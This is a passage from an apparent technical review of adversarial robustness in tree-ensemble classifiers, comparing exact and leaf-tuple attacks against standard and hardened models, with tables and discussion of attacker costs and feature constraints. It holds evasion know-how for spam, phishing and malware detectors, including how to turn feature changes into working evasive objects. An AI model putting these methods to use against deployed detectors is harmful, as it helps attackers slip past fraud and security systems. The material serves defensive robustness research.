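Groot finds the best worst-case split quickly, without TREANT's slow numerical optimisation, and was among the most robust methods on both datasets. In the study's fraud results, four-case splitting scored 0.41, compared with 0.03 for ordinary boosted trees, although the study concludes that it brought no improvement.

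Equal accuracy with and without an attack can be misleading, since an attack can't change the output of a model that gives every input the same answer. The study notes that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the larger class, which for a fraud detector would mean missing most of the fraud.

Groot forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, which matters when a developer wants to check the robustness of many candidate models.

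### How much further the attacker has to go

Zhang and colleagues attacked standard boosted trees and versions hardened with four-case splitting. The next table gives L∞ distances averaged over up to 500 inputs, or 50 where the exact solver was slow.

| Dataset | Exact, standard | Exact, hardened | Leaf-tuple attack, standard | Leaf-tuple attack, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.298 |
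| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| MNIST 2 or 6 | 0.065 | 0.317 | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The exact distance grew twentyfold on MNIST but only about twofold on HIGGS. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold in the middle of the range is far from both. The physics measurements in HIGGS are spread more evenly, so probably few thresholds are far from the data. Hardening also lowered accuracy on HIGGS from 76.0% to 70.9% in the original tests by Chen and colleagues, while accuracy on MNIST stayed at 98.0%.

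Robust splitting also avoided the trade-off that Kantchelian and colleagues found with adversarial boosting. On the same task of telling 2s from 6s, the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, computed exactly, rose from 0.183 to 0.803 under L2 and from 0.568 to 1.78 under L1, although training considered only L∞ changes.

After hardening, the exact solver's time per input rose from about 6 to 13 minutes on MNIST but fell from 52 to 45 minutes on HIGGS.

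The leaf-tuple attack has similar absolute errors on the hardened and unhardened MNIST models, at 0.020 and 0.015. It overshoots the exact average distance by 7% on the hardened model, compared with 107% on the unhardened one, mainly because the distance is larger after hardening. Since the attack's estimate for the unhardened model is more than twice the exact distance, the estimated gain from hardening is only tenfold, half the real one.

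### How a weak attack distorts the result

Zhang and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on the hardened models, using up to 5,000 inputs for the approximate attacks and up to 1,000 for the exact solver. Bosch is a dataset from a factory production line.

| Hardened model | Exact | Leaf-tuple attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.389 | 0.513 |
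| Fashion-MNIST | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.154 | 0.254 |
| Bosch | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.337 | 0.343 |
| Diabetes | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.119 |

Fooling the hardened MNIST model takes an average change of just over a quarter of the brightness range. An evaluator who used only Sign-OPT would think it takes about half.

Weak attacks can also overstate the benefit of hardening. Cube's average distance on the diabetes models rose from 0.080 to 0.230, almost threefold, while the exact distance only doubled. Cube's average was fairly close to the optimum on the standard model but far above it on the hardened one.

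An attack can also understate the gain from hardening. Sign-OPT shows a gain of only 2.6 times on MNIST because it missed most of the nearby adversarial examples for the standard model. On the phishing data, ZOO even shows a change in the wrong direction. XGBoost's index fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO after the retraining that doubled it under Square Attack. An evaluator should therefore test both the standard and hardened models with the strongest available attack.

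### Does the smallest change matter?

All these results measure the smallest change, but an attacker may not care how small the change is, as one NeurIPS reviewer of the leaf-tuple attack suggested. A spammer, for example, wants the message to get through and may be willing to rewrite all of it.

The usual reply is that r* measures the model's worst case, whatever a particular attacker prefers. Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation to uncover a model's true weakness. If no adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.2, every attacker limited to changes of at most 0.2 will fail.

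This is a good reply as long as the distance reflects the attacker's real limits. If the attacker must obey additional rules, r* can understate robustness, because rules can only remove adversarial examples and the nearest permitted one may be farther away. If some features are very easy to change, a large r* can be falsely reassuring, because the attacker can make the large change.

Hardening against the wrong distance can also produce a worse model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four points in their cost-aware work. The best split for an L∞ attacker seems to guarantee 75% accuracy, but a realistic attacker, who can raise one feature more easily than lower it, reduces this to 50%. A split chosen for the realistic attacker classifies all four points correctly, even under attack.

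### Costs and forbidden changes

To train against such an attacker, Chen and colleagues give each feature separate allowances for increases and decreases. An expert sorts the changes into four levels by how much they would hurt the attacker, through lost money or lost function, and less harmful changes get larger allowances. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency can't remove the mining code without losing the income from it.

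On a dataset of spam links from Twitter, the total cost of evading the best of their 19 robust models was 10.6 times the cost of evading a normally trained model. They measured this with the exact mixed-integer attack, using cost weights matched to the training assumptions. The result shows that the method achieves its goal under those assumptions, but a real spammer's costs might be different. Larger allowances generally reduced accuracy and didn't always make the model more robust.

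An attack can use the same costs, which become coefficients of the objective in the integer program. In the leaf-tuple attack, the cost of a tuple is the sum of the costs of moving each feature into the tuple's box. Clipping still finds the lowest-cost point in the box, provided that moving a feature further from the victim's value never lowers the cost.

Immutable features and one-way changes are just as easy to handle, because they limit each feature to a permitted range. The integer program fixes the results of tests that the range already determines. The leaf-tuple attack discards every tuple whose box doesn't overlap the permitted ranges. The distances to the remaining tuples stay the same, because the victim's own values are always permitted and moving a feature towards its original value never takes it out of its range.

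If b in the example ensemble can only fall, leaves 4 and 7 become unreachable because both require a higher b than the victim's, and no adversarial tuple remains. The random starting points must satisfy the same constraints, or the search may begin from an input that the attacker could never produce.

Calzavara and colleagues describe the attacker with a list of permitted edits, each of which uses a set amount of a total budget. On the census data, the budget is at most 120 units. Lowering the reported education by one level uses 20, and adding up to $2,000 to capital gains uses 50. Some edits have conditions, such as in the wine data, where the attacker can raise the alcohol content by half a percentage point only if it is below 11%. Each edit changes one feature and depends only on that feature's value, so the budget needed to reach a tuple is still a sum over features.

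### When features depend on each other

Linked features are harder for the leaf-tuple attack to handle. Rajhans and Khawarey give the example of network records, in which the number of packets limits the number of bytes. Suppose a in the example ensemble is the number of packets, b is their total size in kilobytes, and a packet holds at most 3 kilobytes. Every real record then satisfies b ≤ 3a. The victim input (1, 3) is one full packet.

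The unrestricted attack raises b to just above 5 and leaves a at 1, but a single packet can't hold 5 kilobytes. The attacker has to add a second packet, which raises a to 2. The new input is still in the tuple (1, 4, 5) and has a score of +1, but its L1 distance is 3 instead of 2.

Clipping misses this because it moves each feature separately. To get the right distance, the attack would have to solve a small optimisation problem for every tuple. Since a run can examine tens of thousands of tuples, this would make the attack much slower.

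Checking pairs of leaves for overlap is no longer enough either. For example, one leaf might require a ≤ 1 and another b > 5. Their boxes overlap, and each leaf contains real records, but no real record reaches both.

The search can still concentrate on bounding trees if the rules are linear and the features are continuous. If two points satisfy a linear rule, so does every point on the line between them. Moving the current nearest point towards a nearer neighbour therefore would not break the rule, so only the edge of a leaf box can block the move.

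This argument fails when a rule allows only separate alternatives, including when it requires whole numbers. If a payment must be either "card" or "cash", switching between them changes two features. When different trees test these features, changing one leaf at a time would first produce a payment with both methods or neither. The attack would need a move that changes both features together.

An integer program can express all of these rules. The either-or rule needs only the one-hot constraint described earlier. For b ≤ 3a, the attacker must add variables for the values of a and b and link them to the threshold tests. Those links may need big-M constraints, which tend to weaken the solver's lower bounds. An exact attack with realistic rules can therefore be slower than one without them, even though the rules leave fewer inputs to consider.

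### From a list of numbers to a working attack

A list of features may satisfy every known rule and still not correspond to a real file or website. Malware must still run after the change, and a phishing page must still collect passwords. Researchers call such requirements problem-space constraints, because they apply to the object itself rather than to its features.

Leaf tuples can help here because they give the attacker a range of targets. Any real object whose features fall inside an adversarial box will fool the model, so the attacker doesn't have to match the nearest point exactly. The attacker can edit the object, extract its features again and check the prediction. If the edit also changes other features, the object may end up in a different box, and the search has to continue from there.

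Recent evaluations often omit this step. In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey used five attacks, all of which change features without checking whether the result is valid. They consider this reasonable for phishing pages, which the attacker builds, but less so for network traffic, and they leave attacks restricted to valid network records to future work.
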